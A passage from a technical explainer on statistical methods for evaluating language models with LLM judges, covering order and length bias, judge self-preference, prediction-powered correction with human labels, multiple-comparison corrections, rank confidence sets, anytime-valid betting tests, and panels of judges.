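Grading each answer separately does not remove order effects if the judge uses a rubric. For the least biased judge in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), balancing the order within the rubric changed which answer ranked first in 21% to 38% of cases.

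Evaluators also need to decide how to count ties before they see the results. Suppose A wins 12% of comparisons, B wins 8%, and 80% are ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives A a win rate of 52%, but dropping ties gives 60%. Either can be a reasonable rate to estimate, provided evaluators apply the same rule to the human labels.

Letting the judge declare a tie does not reliably make it more consistent. In Zarei and colleagues' experiments, an "equal" option increased disagreement between the two orders in six of eight settings, because judges often declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. For judges that graded each quality criterion separately, adding both the "equal" option and a written analysis before the verdict cut disagreement by 44% to 65%, but the same summary then won in both orders in only 9% to 29% of pairs. Zarei and colleagues had no human labels, so their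 results don't show whether the judges became more accurate.

### Self-preference and length

Swapping the order of the answers cannot reveal a judge's preference for one of the models, because the judge favours that model's answers in either position. Suppose people prefer model A in half of the comparisons and model B in the other half. If the judge picks A in 85% of the comparisons where people prefer A (its TPR) and in 25% of those where people prefer B (its FPR), A's judged win rate is 55% across both orders combined. When the true win rate is 50%, the judged win rate is also 50% only if TPR and FPR add up to 1.

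Self-preference is a possible cause when the judge is one of the models being compared. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) defines it as how much more likely a judge is to favour its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior one from another model. For this measurement, the paper uses a second model that gets the same questions right and wrong as the judge, since a judge may approve its own mistakes simply because the question is too hard for it. Either self-preference or question difficulty can raise the judge's FPR for its own answers and so distort the comparison.

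The size of self-preference varies. Zarei and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120b judge its own summaries alongside those of three other models, and found no overall self-preference relative to the other judges. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma 4 31B was harsher on the model from its own family. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labeling answers as the judge's own or another model's biases verdicts in both directions, so evaluators should remove model names from the judge's input.

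Differences in length can also favour one model throughout a comparison. In Zarei and colleagues' data, the longer summary won 74% of decided pairs. After they made each model rewrite its summaries to a fixed length, that share fell to 57%, and winners and losers differed by about one word on average. Without human labels, it is impossible to tell how much of the original advantage arose because the longer summaries were better. An evaluator should fix the length only if users would also want answers of that length, because otherwise the comparison is between constrained versions of the models.

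### A paired test with human labels

People can correct all these biases at once, without identifying them, by labelling both models' answers to a random sample of prompts. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply PPI++ to the per-prompt differences. If d is the difference between the two human labels and g the difference between the two judge labels, the estimated gap is

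(average d) + λ·(average g on judge-only prompts − average g on labelled prompts).

The best weight is λ* = [Cov(d, g) / Var(g)] · n/(n + m), where m and n now count prompts. With this weight, the variance is

[Var(d)/m]·[1 − ρ_d²·n/(n + m)],

where ρ_d is the correlation between the human and judge differences. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased even if the judge favours one model.

This example reuses the two equally good models and their earlier pattern of right and wrong answers. People label both answers to 300 prompts and find that only A is right on 30 and only B is right on another 30, a gap of 0. The judge grades another 5,000 prompts. Its gap (A − B) is −6 points on these and, say, −5 on the labelled ones. With λ = 0.35, the combined estimate is 0 + 0.35 × (−6 + 5), which shrinks the judge's false gap to about −0.3 points, with a 95% interval from −4.8 to +4.2.

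Adding the judge reduces the margin of error only from 5.1 points, with human labels alone, to 4.5. The squared correlation (ρ²) between the judge's labels and the true ones is 0.48 for A and 0.28 for B, but only 0.22 for the differences between A and B. On most prompts the two models are both right or both wrong, so any difference between the judge's two labels is an error. These prompts account for 60% of the cases where its labels differ. An evaluator who plans a comparison from a judge's ρ² on single outputs may therefore collect too few human labels. To detect a true gap of 3 points with 80% power, people would have to label both answers to about 1,440 prompts, compared with 1,740 without the judge.

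Gao and colleagues tested the method on six machine-translation datasets, with 20 to 200 human-labelled inputs and 800 more that only an automatic metric had scored. Intervals from one LLM-based metric alone contained the true difference between two systems about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human labels alone. Using different inputs for the two systems increased the variance in nearly every case, on average by 11% to 167% depending on the dataset.

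With few labels, the normal-curve version of the test can reject too often. Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random, but it assumes that human and judge differences are jointly symmetric around their averages. Yes/no labels from a judge that favours one model cannot meet that condition, because g can only be −1, 0 or 1 and so cannot be symmetric around −0.06. Arawjo's PPI-corrected paired t-test has better support for such labels, because Arawjo checked it in simulations with yes/no data. For this paired test, Arawjo's minimum of 30 human labels means 30 prompts with both answers labelled.

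The correction can also reveal a real gain that the judge's scores hide. In a synthetic example from Arawjo, a new prompt improved written feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also made it shorter, and the judge gave longer feedback higher scores. The judge's scores agreed closely with human scores, yet on 60 items they showed a difference of −0.08 between the prompts. With human scores for 15 of those items, the corrected estimate was +1.43, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

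### Showing that a model is no worse

The paired test can also be used to check the non-inferiority claim described earlier. With a tolerance of δ, the new model passes at α = 5% if the estimated gap (new − old) minus 1.645 standard errors is above −δ. In the 300-prompt example, this lower limit is −4.1 points for A, so A passes with a tolerance of 5 points but fails with a tolerance of 3.

Raw judge labels are especially risky for claims that two models are equivalent. If the judge has the same error rates on both models, it only makes it harder to show that one is better, but it makes it too easy to show that they are equivalent. If J is 0.6, a true gap of 8 points appears as 4.8, and with enough labels the models will pass as equivalent to within 5 points. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) ran an equivalence test of this kind on 635 pairs of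 judge verdicts with a 5-point margin. The test shows that the judge's pass rates are close, but the true rates could be further apart.

*PersonalAI 2.0* (2026) treats a lack of significance as equivalence. It used McNemar's test to compare judge and human labels, found no significant difference in 14 of 15 cases, and took this as validation of the judge. Conversely, a significant difference can be small. In *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, four models scored significantly differently in the two languages, but the differences were under 5 points, within the benchmark's 10-point margin.

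Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original and found none with a margin (the largest difference that still counts as a match) stated in advance. Singh also used the rate at which the two models' results differ on individual questions to calculate how many questions such a claim needs. At the median rate of 12%, if the models are truly equal, a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin needs 1,855 questions for 80% power. A two-sided equivalence test has only about 60% power with that many questions and needs about 2,570 to reach 80%. These figures assume a true label for every answer.

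### Checks before claiming that one model is better

1. Fix the claim, the margin and the rule for ties before collecting labels. Run both models on the same prompts, and note which prompts belong together.
2. Remove model names. In pairwise grading, have the judge see every pair in both orders.
3. Draw prompts at random, in whole groups if they are related. Have people label both models' answers without knowing which model wrote them.
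4. For pass/fail labels, estimate TPR and FPR for each model, with intervals. Calculate J and ΔJ. If J is near zero for either model, rely on the human labels or find a better judge.
5. Correct each model with its own labels, even if the error rates look similar. Shared rates need evidence precise enough to rule out a bias as large as the gap in question.
6. Run the paired PPI test on the differences, or PPI++ on the win rate, with clustered standard errors where prompts are related. Compare the result with the human-only estimate. If the two differ by more than chance allows, check how the labelled prompts were chosen.
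7. Claim that A is better only if the whole corrected interval for A − B lies above zero, or above 0.5 for a win rate. If it includes that value, the comparison is undecided unless the interval also meets the margin set in step 1. Comparing more than two models, or stopping as soon as the result looks clear, requires further corrections.

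## Ranking many models and testing as labels arrive

A 5% significance level limits the chance of a false positive to 5% for a single test, run once. The chance of at least one false positive grows when an evaluator compares many models, and also when they check the results repeatedly as labels arrive.

Ten models make 45 pairs. If all ten are equally good and the evaluator tests each pair at 5%, the expected number of false differences is 45 × 0.05, or 2.25. The chance of at least one is about 63%. (Independent tests would make it 90%, but pairs that share a model tend to go wrong together.)

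Repeated testing has a similar effect on a single pair of models. Suppose an evaluator compares two equally good models at the 5% significance level after each equal-sized batch of labels and stops at the first significant result. The false positive rate is 14% with up to 5 tests, 19% with up to 10 and 32% with up to 50, and it approaches 100% as the maximum number of tests grows without limit.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated both problems together. Six equally accurate models answered 2,000 questions, and the tests corrected for the number of model pairs. With one planned look, at most 3.6% of runs produced a false statement. With 200 looks, 30% did with exact McNemar tests and 51% with a normal approximation.

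### Correcting for many comparisons

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the significant results, where the share is counted as zero if nothing is significant.

Evaluators should control the family-wise rate when a single false claim does real damage, as in a published ranking or a release decision. The false discovery rate suits screening, where a later check will catch mistakes. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 small changes to a model, of which 100 are equally large improvements and the rest do nothing. Uncorrected tests with 80% power find about 80 real improvements and 45 false ones. Holding the false discovery rate at 10% finds about 47 real improvements and 5 false ones, while holding the family-wise rate at 5% finds only about 8 real ones.

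The Bonferroni correction described earlier, which compares each of k p-values with α/k, controls the family-wise error rate. Holm's correction also controls it and is never less powerful. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with α/k, the second with α/(k − 1) and so on, and rejects hypotheses until a p-value exceeds its limit. The table applies both corrections to the six pairs among four models. It also shows the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate by finding the largest p-value within its limit and rejecting that hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values.

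| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 0.006 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 0.011 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 0.014 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 0.200 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Significant results | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Holm's correction works no matter how the tests depend on one another. If j null hypotheses are true, at least j hypotheses remain when the procedure first rejects a true one, so the p-value threshold at that point is at most α/j. The chance that any of the j true hypotheses has a p-value that small is at most α. Benjamini–Hochberg needs independent tests or certain kinds of positive dependence. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version, which the alternative annotator test uses, needs neither but would give only two significant results here.

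Correcting for 45 pairwise comparisons lowers the strictest significance threshold to 0.0011, and reaching 80% power at that threshold takes about 2.1 times as many prompts as a single test at 5%.

### Why a precise score can have an uncertain rank

A model's rank depends on how its score compares with every other model's, and good models often have similar scores. Suppose ten models score from 80.0% to 84.5%, in steps of half a point, on the same 5,000 prompts with true labels. Each score has a margin of error of about 1.1 points. If any two models differ on 15% of prompts, only models at least 2 points apart are significantly different after Holm's correction for multiple comparisons.

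These comparisons give a confidence set for each model's rank. The set runs from 1 plus the number of models that are significantly better to the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. The fifth model in the example has one model significantly above it and two significantly below, so its rank could be anything from 2 to 8. The top model's rank could be anything from 1 to 4. If all the comparisons are correct, all the rank sets are too, so they need no further correction.

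Real leaderboards can be much less certain. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026 had a rank set of 1 to 29. The top five models had an average of 27 possible ranks each.

### Combining a judge with adaptively collected votes

A judge could shrink these sets, but ordinary PPI assumes a random sample. It does not apply when voting sites choose which models to compare based partly on earlier votes, as they often do. Sargent and colleagues' method, PP-Rank, accounts for this choice.

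The method gives each model a Bradley–Terry score, β, so that model i beats model j with probability 1/(1 + e^−(β_i − β_j)). The judge predicts votes for every pair of models on a large set of prompts. The method then uses human votes to correct the judge's average error, dividing each vote's contribution by the probability that the site chose that pair. A vote on a pair that the site shows 2% of the time therefore counts 25 times as much as one on a pair it shows half the time. As in PPI++, a weight reduces the judge's influence when its predictions are poor.

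To obtain rank sets for ten models, the method simulates the largest standardised error among the 45 pairwise score differences and uses its 95th percentile as the critical value for all 45 confidence intervals. These intervals are narrower than Bonferroni's because the simulation includes the correlations between the differences.

Sargent and colleagues tested PP-Rank on answers from ten models, with 10,000 votes and 30,000 prompts that only the judge had assessed. Most of the sampled comparisons were among the five leading models. Under this sampling rule, the 90% intervals from PPI++ without the correction for pair selection never contained the true difference for at least one pair. PP-Rank's lowest coverage for any pair was 88%.

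| Result | Votes only, weighted | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of the scores | 0.0112 | 0.0072 |
| Average number of ranks in a set | 2.07 | 1.87 |
| Runs that recovered the exact order | 29% | 36% |

The gain was larger when the sampling rule concentrated on finding the best model. Votes alone identified it with confidence in 52% of runs, and PP-Rank did so in 74%. In all these experiments, a reward model, which scores answers automatically, supplied the "human" votes. The experiments are good evidence that the statistics work, but weaker evidence of how much a judge would help with real voters.

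PP-Rank's guarantee is asymptotic and covers one evaluation time fixed in advance. It also requires the site to keep showing every pair of models with some minimum probability. Sargent and colleagues prove that if votes are noisy and a pair's probability falls to zero, its win rate can't be estimated with the usual precision, even with a judge.

### A test that allows stopping at any time

The betting bounds described earlier can also give a test that remains valid however often the evaluator looks. The imaginary stake, now called wealth, again starts at 1, and each observation Z multiplies it by

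1 + λ(Z − null value).

As before, the evaluator fixes the bet λ before seeing Z and rejects the null hypothesis if wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level.

Suppose people compare models A and B, and Z is 1 when A wins and 0 when B wins. The null hypothesis is that A wins at most half the time. With λ = 1, a win for A multiplies wealth by 1 + (1 − 0.5) = 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 1 + (0 − 0.5) = 0.5.

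| Vote | Winner | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| 2 | A | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | B | 0.5 | 1.13 |
| 4 | A | 1.5 | 1.69 |
| 5 | A | 1.5 | 2.53 |
| 6 | A | 1.5 | 3.80 |

Five more wins in a row would bring wealth to 28.8, and the evaluator could stop and declare A better.

If A's true win rate is one half, the multiplier averages 1, so wealth does not grow on average. Under this null hypothesis, the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality). To see why, suppose α = 0.05 and we stop the first time wealth reaches 20. If that happens with probability q, expected wealth on stopping is at least 20q. No stopping rule can raise expected wealth above 1 in a game without favourable bets, so q is at most 1/20.

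An e-value is a nonnegative quantity whose expectation is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. Wealth at any stopping time is an e-value, and large values are evidence against the null.

A poor choice of λ reduces power but does not affect validity. If A wins 60% of votes, wealth tends to shrink with λ = 1. The best λ is 0.4, and wealth then reaches 20 after about 150 votes on average. A test with a single planned look needs about the same number for 80% power, but the evaluator rarely knows the best λ in advance. Many methods therefore split the initial wealth among several values of λ and add up the results.

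### SOLD: deciding whether an update helped

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) combines a betting test with a judge to decide whether an update improved a model. In its procedure, SOLD, each prompt's outcome Y is the paired difference from the last section (1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise). The average of Y, written θ, is the change in accuracy. If both versions give the same final answer, Y is 0 and the prompt needs no label.

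Before labelling starts, the judge assigns probabilities to the three outcomes of each prompt. These give a predicted outcome m for the prompt and an average prediction μ over all prompts. SOLD then draws one prompt at a time, with probability r times what uniform sampling would give it, and a person labels it. The judge-corrected value of that label is

Z = μ + (Y − m)/r.

Suppose μ is 0.06 and the judge predicts 0.5 for a prompt that SOLD draws twice as often as uniform sampling would. If only the new version is right, Z is 0.06 + 0.5/2 = 0.31. If only the old version is right, Z is 0.06 − 1.5/2 = −0.69.

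Dividing by r cancels the unequal sampling, so the second term averages θ − μ and Z averages θ. This holds however inaccurate the judge's predictions are, provided every prompt that could need correcting has some chance of being selected. An inaccurate judge makes Z more variable and the test slower, but does not raise the error rate.

SOLD runs four betting tests on the same labels, where δ is the largest change the developer considers negligible.

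| Decision | Null hypotheses to reject |
|---|---|
| Improved | θ ≤ δ |
| Worsened | θ ≥ −δ |
| Negligible change | θ ≥ δ and θ ≤ −δ |

Each test rejects its null hypothesis when its wealth reaches 2/α, which is 40 at a 5% level. A wrong decision requires one of the two tests to reject a true null hypothesis. Each does so with probability at most α/2, so the total probability of error is at most α, whatever the true change and whenever labelling stops.

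A developer who checks many updates can control the false discovery rate by using the final wealth from each test as an e-value. Given K e-values and a target rate α, the e-Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest k for which the k largest e-values are all at least K/(kα), and rejects the corresponding k null hypotheses. It allows any dependence between updates. With 20 updates and a 10% target, a single rejection requires an e-value of at least 200, while five rejections require e-values of at least 40 each.

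### Why labelling only the uncertain cases can backfire

Neyman allocation assigns more human labels where the judge is unsure, in proportion to the standard deviation of the judge's predicted outcome. This minimises the variance of the estimate when the judge's probabilities are correct. A betting test must also keep its wealth above zero whichever label arrives.

Suppose the judge gives a probability of 0.99 that only the new version is right, and splits the rest equally between the other two outcomes. The prediction is 0.985, but the outcome could still be −1. If μ is 0.06 and the design labels this prompt a tenth as often as uniform sampling would, an outcome of −1 would give Z = 0.06 − 1.985/0.1, or about −19.8.

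With a δ of 0.05, the bet λ must stay below about 0.05 to keep wealth from becoming negative. Uniform sampling would allow a bet of about 0.5 for the same prompt. If the true gain is 9 points, wealth takes an average of at least 1,800 draws to reach 40 with the smaller bet, and at least about 180 with the larger one. The limit on λ applies even if no label of −1 ever arrives.

SOLD therefore gives each prompt a chance of being labelled that is at least proportional to how far its outcome could fall below the prediction. Above that minimum, it favours the prompts expected to make wealth grow fastest. In Zhou and colleagues' hardest simulated case, the true gain was 7 points, the tolerance was 5 points and the pool had 3,000 prompts. As the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%, the number of labels Neyman allocation needed rose from 1,426 to 2,743. SOLD needed 518 labels with the 99.9%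 accurate judge.

*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) also found that targeting uncertainty performed badly, probably for a different reason. A prompt on which voters split evenly provides little evidence about which model is better. In the paper's betting tests, choosing prompts with the most uncertain votes beat uniform sampling in only 12% to 38% of trials, depending on the dataset. Having a language model pick prompts likely to produce a clear preference beat it in 57% to 59% of trials, a modest gain.

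Choosing which models to compare saved more. A sorting algorithm selected the pairs and gave larger error allowances to the comparisons that were harder to settle. The resulting rankings used about 7% to 22% of the available comparisons and agreed with the preference data nearly as well as rankings fitted to all of them. The algorithm is guaranteed, with high probability, to return the order it would produce if every comparison were correct. Preferences sometimes formed cycles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so there may be no single true order to recover.

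### SOLD on real updates

EVOUNA contains human verdicts on the answers of five question-answering systems. Zhou and colleagues treated four pairs of these systems as updates, including ChatGPT to GPT-4. They tested each pair on two sets of 3,019 and 1,938 questions, with tolerances of 5 and 10 points. The judge averaged the probabilities of two language models and agreed with the annotators on 95.1% of answers.

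Either SOLD or a version of it that refits the judge's probabilities as labels arrive needed the fewest labels in 12 of the 16 cases. Uniform sampling without a judge needed 2.39 times as many labels as SOLD on average. The savings were smaller in the four cases where the update was a real improvement, because the gain exceeded the tolerance by only 0.8 to 2.4 points. In those cases, labelling every question where the answers differed would have taken only 1.94 times as many labels as SOLD.

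On MMLU-Pro, the answer key replaced human labels, and Claude Opus 5.5 was the judge. The updates were between older Llama and Mistral models, with tolerances of 2 and 10 points.

| Method | Labels needed, relative to SOLD |
|---|---|
| SOLD with refitting | 0.86 |
| SOLD | 1 |
| Uniform sampling, judge-corrected | 1.36 |
| Half Neyman, half uniform, judge-corrected | 1.82 |
| Uniform sampling, no judge | 5.41 |
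| Neyman allocation, judge-corrected | 9.47 |

Most of the saving came from the judge's correction, which a developer can get with uniform sampling. Choosing the prompts well added a smaller gain, and choosing them badly more than cancelled the judge's benefit. The judge was far stronger than the models it assessed, so the factor-of-two limit of Dorner and colleagues did not apply. Savings should be smaller for a developer testing an update to a frontier model.

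No method made a wrong decision in any of the 28,800 runs on the two datasets. SOLD's conclusion is about the accuracy change on the chosen pool of prompts, so a developer who wants to generalise beyond that pool must also account for how it was sampled.

### Leaderboards that remain valid at every look

Khosravi and Huo extend betting tests to whole leaderboards. For every ordered pair of models, they track the wealth from betting that the first will outscore the second on the next question. They then test complete orderings. The ordering A above B above C, for example, is wrong if B beats A, C beats A or C beats B. If the average wealth from the bets on those three outcomes reaches 20, the method discards the ordering. It reports only what all the surviving orderings have in common.

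The method needs no extra correction for the number of orderings, because only one ordering is true and a false statement can appear only if that ordering is discarded. The chance of discarding it is at most 5%, because an average of valid wealths is still valid however the models' scores depend on one another. Three models have 13 possible orderings, including ties, but eight have 545,835, so for larger leaderboards the method uses a shortcut that may certify fewer comparisons.

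In the simulation with six tied models and 200 looks, the exact method produced a false statement in 1.6% of runs. On real results for the twenty highest-scoring of 395 models, it had certified half of the true pairwise differences on MMLU by the halfway point, but only 22% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and none on the ARC-Challenge science questions. An evaluator can also stop running a model once the question about that model is settled, such as whether it belongs in the top three. Identifying the top three of the 395 models took 6.2% of a full MMLU evaluation.

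*Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) further reduces the number of questions or model queries needed when the evaluator only wants to know the best K models. Its method, PACE, tests each possible set of K models and bets on the comparisons that most contradict it. To find the top 5 of 15 models on six benchmarks, PACE needed 41% to 47% fewer questions on average than Khosravi and Huo's method when every model answered every question. When only selected models answered each question, it used 36% to 38% fewer model queries than Khosravi and Huo's early-stopping version.

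If a judge provides the scores, these leaderboard guarantees apply only to the ranking by the judge's rates. In the earlier example, two equally accurate models had judged rates of 69% and 75%. An anytime-valid leaderboard would almost certainly end up declaring the second model better, which would be correct for the judge's scores but not for accuracy.

*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents BB-EDGE, a method that certifies differences in the average score models would get over repeated runs of a fixed benchmark. On GSM8K, it certified a difference for 41 of 45 model pairs after two runs. On MT-Bench, MiniMax-M3 supplied the scores, so the certified differences there are differences in MiniMax-M3's ratings.

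| Method | What its guarantee concerns | Valid at any stopping time |
|---|---|---|
| PP-Rank | Human preferences | No |
| Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' sorting method | Human preferences | Yes |
| SOLD | Human labels on a fixed pool of prompts | Yes |
| Khosravi and Huo's leaderboard | Benchmark scores | Yes |
| PACE | Benchmark scores | Yes |
| BB-EDGE | Expected scores on a fixed benchmark, including any judge's ratings | Yes, after each complete run |

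Combining two of these methods should produce an anytime-valid leaderboard for human labels. Khosravi and Huo's elimination of orderings requires only that each pair's wealth be valid, so an evaluator could calculate the wealths from SOLD's judge-corrected values instead of raw scores. People would still have to label enough of each model's answers to separate it from its closest rivals, and neither paper tests how many that would take.

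## Repeated runs, panels of judges and abstention

Evaluators often try to improve a judge's verdicts by running it several times, combining several judges, or keeping only the verdicts in which the judge is confident. Each method can make single verdicts more reliable, but evaluators still need human labels to get an accurate score.

### Random variation and systematic error

A judge may label the same output differently from one run to the next. Let q be the probability that it labels a given output 1, so that its rate p is the average of q over all outputs. If the judge grades n outputs R times each and the evaluator averages all the labels, the expected squared error of the result is

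(p − θ)² + Var(q)/n + [average of q(1 − q)]/(nR).

The terms are the squared bias, the variation between outputs, and the judge's randomness. Judging more outputs reduces the last two, while running the judge more times on each output reduces only its randomness.

In an earlier example, a model was right half the time and the judge marked 60% of its answers correct. Suppose two runs of this judge disagree on 5% of answers, which makes the average of q(1 − q) half of that, or 0.025. With 1,000 answers and one run each, the standard error is 1.55 points. Judging each answer ten times lowers it to 1.47 points. Using the same 10,000 judge calls to grade 10,000 different answers would lower it to 0.49 points. The bias is 10 points in all three cases.

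Repeated runs make the judge slightly more useful for PPI++, because averaging out the noise raises the correlation between the judge's scores and the true labels. In this example, an unlimited number of runs would raise ρ² from 0.375 to 0.42 and reduce the number of human labels needed by about 7%.

A 5% disagreement rate between repeated runs is realistic. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times on identical inputs at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. Two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 4.9% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts. The disagreements were confined to the 12.5% of comparisons where at least one of the ten runs differed, and on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Among the other judges, the overall disagreement rate ranged from 0.13% for Claude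 Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another benchmark.

Ayyagari suspects that the variation comes from the cloud systems that serve these models, where rounding can depend on which other requests the hardware is processing, but did not test this. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) cites an earlier study that found no variation in open-weight judges run locally at temperature zero, which fits this explanation.

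This randomness had little effect on Gemini's judgments overall, and the top five in its ranking of ten models were the same in all ten runs. The choice of prompts mattered more. Six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models on Arena-Hard were too close to separate, and Ayyagari found that a perfectly repeatable judge would also have left six unresolved. Sonnet 4.5 was noisier, and its top three changed in at least half of the comparisons between runs.

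Judges often disagree with each other more than one judge disagrees with itself across repeated runs. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored the same answers ten times with one judge and once with each of three judges. Depending on the metric, the standard deviation was 0.04 to 0.05 across runs and 0.10 to 0.22 across judges. One judge gave an average faithfulness score of 0.898 and another gave 0.823, and rerunning either judge would not close that gap.

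A majority vote over repeated runs recovers the verdict the judge usually gives. Yagubyan found that on closely matched answers, a vote needed 11 runs on average to match the judge's 50-run majority with 95% probability. That majority can still be wrong. If a judge mislabels an output in 60% of runs, a vote over 11 runs is wrong 75% of the time, and a vote over 101 runs 98% of the time. Voting also changes the judge's TPR and FPR, so the evaluator has to use the same number of runs on the calibration set.

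Rerunning one prompt also cannot show how much the verdicts depend on its wording. Zhu points out that measuring this requires several phrasings of the instruction.

### Majority votes and shared mistakes

A panel of different judges can cancel errors specific to one judge. If every judge is wrong on 20% of outputs and their errors are independent, the majority vote of nine judges is wrong only when at least five err on the same output, which happens 2% of the time. The majority's error rate approaches zero as such a panel grows, provided each judge is right more than half the time (the Condorcet jury theorem, 1785).

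Judges that make the same mistakes gain much less from voting. Suppose the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r, and each judge's error indicator (1 if it is wrong, 0 if not) has variance v. The average of k indicators then has variance

(v/k)·[1 + (k − 1)r].

An average of k independent indicators would have variance v/k. The panel is therefore as informative, in this sense, as

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

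independent judges. For nine judges with r = 0.44, that is 9/4.52, or about two. However many judges the evaluator adds, the number can't exceed 1/r, which is 2.3 here.

| Judges | Majority error if independent | Effective votes, r = 0.2 | Effective votes, r = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 10.4% | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5.8% | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 2.0% | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 5.0 | 2.3 |

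The formula gives the variance of the average vote, which does not determine how often the majority is wrong. In one example, nine judges each err 20% of the time and their errors have a correlation of r = 0.44. If all nine copy one verdict on 44% of outputs and err independently on the rest, the majority errs about 10% of the time. If the correlation arises because some outputs are harder for every judge, and difficulty follows a beta distribution, the majority errs about 17% of the time.

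The figure of 0.44 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on four datasets. In three of them, the task is to judge how one statement relates to others, for example whether it follows from them or contradicts them. For each of these items, 100 people provided labels, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The fourth, RewardBench, contains pairs of answers in which the better one is known. Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset and used each judge's error rates to predict how accurate the panel would be if the judges' errors were independent.

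| Dataset | Error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous mistake would have been almost impossible. Choosing judges from different developers helped little, since the average error correlation was 0.39 for judges from different developers and 0.44 for judges from the same one. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude and Gemini. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average to 0.46.

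Some of the correlation on the first three datasets may come from disputed labels. If people split 55 to 45 on an item, every judge that chooses the minority label is counted as wrong together. But the panel still had only 2.7 effective votes on the MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, and RewardBench, which has fixed answers, had the highest average correlation of the four datasets. The comparison with the best judge is less fair to the panel, because an evaluator needs human labels to find out which judge is best.

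An evaluator who only needs a model's average score can get much of a panel's benefit without having every judge grade every output. *CyclicJudge* (2026) assigns judges to outputs in rotation, so that differences in strictness between judges cancel out in the average, although any bias the whole panel shares remains.

### What a panel costs in human labels

The correction methods for a single judge also work for a panel if the evaluator treats the panel's combined verdict as a single judge's label and measures that label's TPR and FPR on the calibration set. This holds however correlated the judges are. Choosing the judges and learning how to weight them requires human labels separate from the calibration set, as does choosing a single judge.

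Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) measured this cost in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, using seven judges on four benchmarks. They compared simple rules, which average the votes or give each judge a weight, with a table that estimates the true label separately for every combination of verdicts. The table can capture patterns such as "trust judge A unless B and C both disagree", but seven judges with two possible verdicts produce 128 combinations, and allowing ties raises that to 2,187.

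With 20 to 800 human labels for fitting, the simple rules had a lower average error than the table in 16 of 20 combinations of benchmark and number of labels, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. The difference was often small. On Arena100K, a set of human preferences, the mean squared error with 400 labels was 0.2324 for the simple rules and 0.2331 for the table. On a separate safety task, when the table used all seven judges, 21% of test outputs had a combination of judgments that never appeared in the fitting data.

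The table performed best on artificial data where the true label depended on how six judges' verdicts combined, but only once there were enough labels to cover the combinations. Zhu and colleagues suggest using a quarter of the labels to rank the judges, half to fit the combining rules and a quarter to choose between them. An evaluator with 400 human labels would have only 200 for fitting and none left for correcting the final score. Unless a panel is much better than its best member, those labels are probably more useful in the calibration set of a single judge.

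### Estimating error rates without human labels

In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a method for estimating observers' error rates when nobody knows the true labels. The method can also be applied to LLM judges.

1. Take the majority verdict on each output as a first guess at its true label.
2. Estimate each judge's TPR and FPR against these guesses.
3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each output's true label is 1, giving more weight to judges that appear accurate.
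4. Repeat the last two steps, with these probabilities in place of the guesses, until the estimates stop changing.

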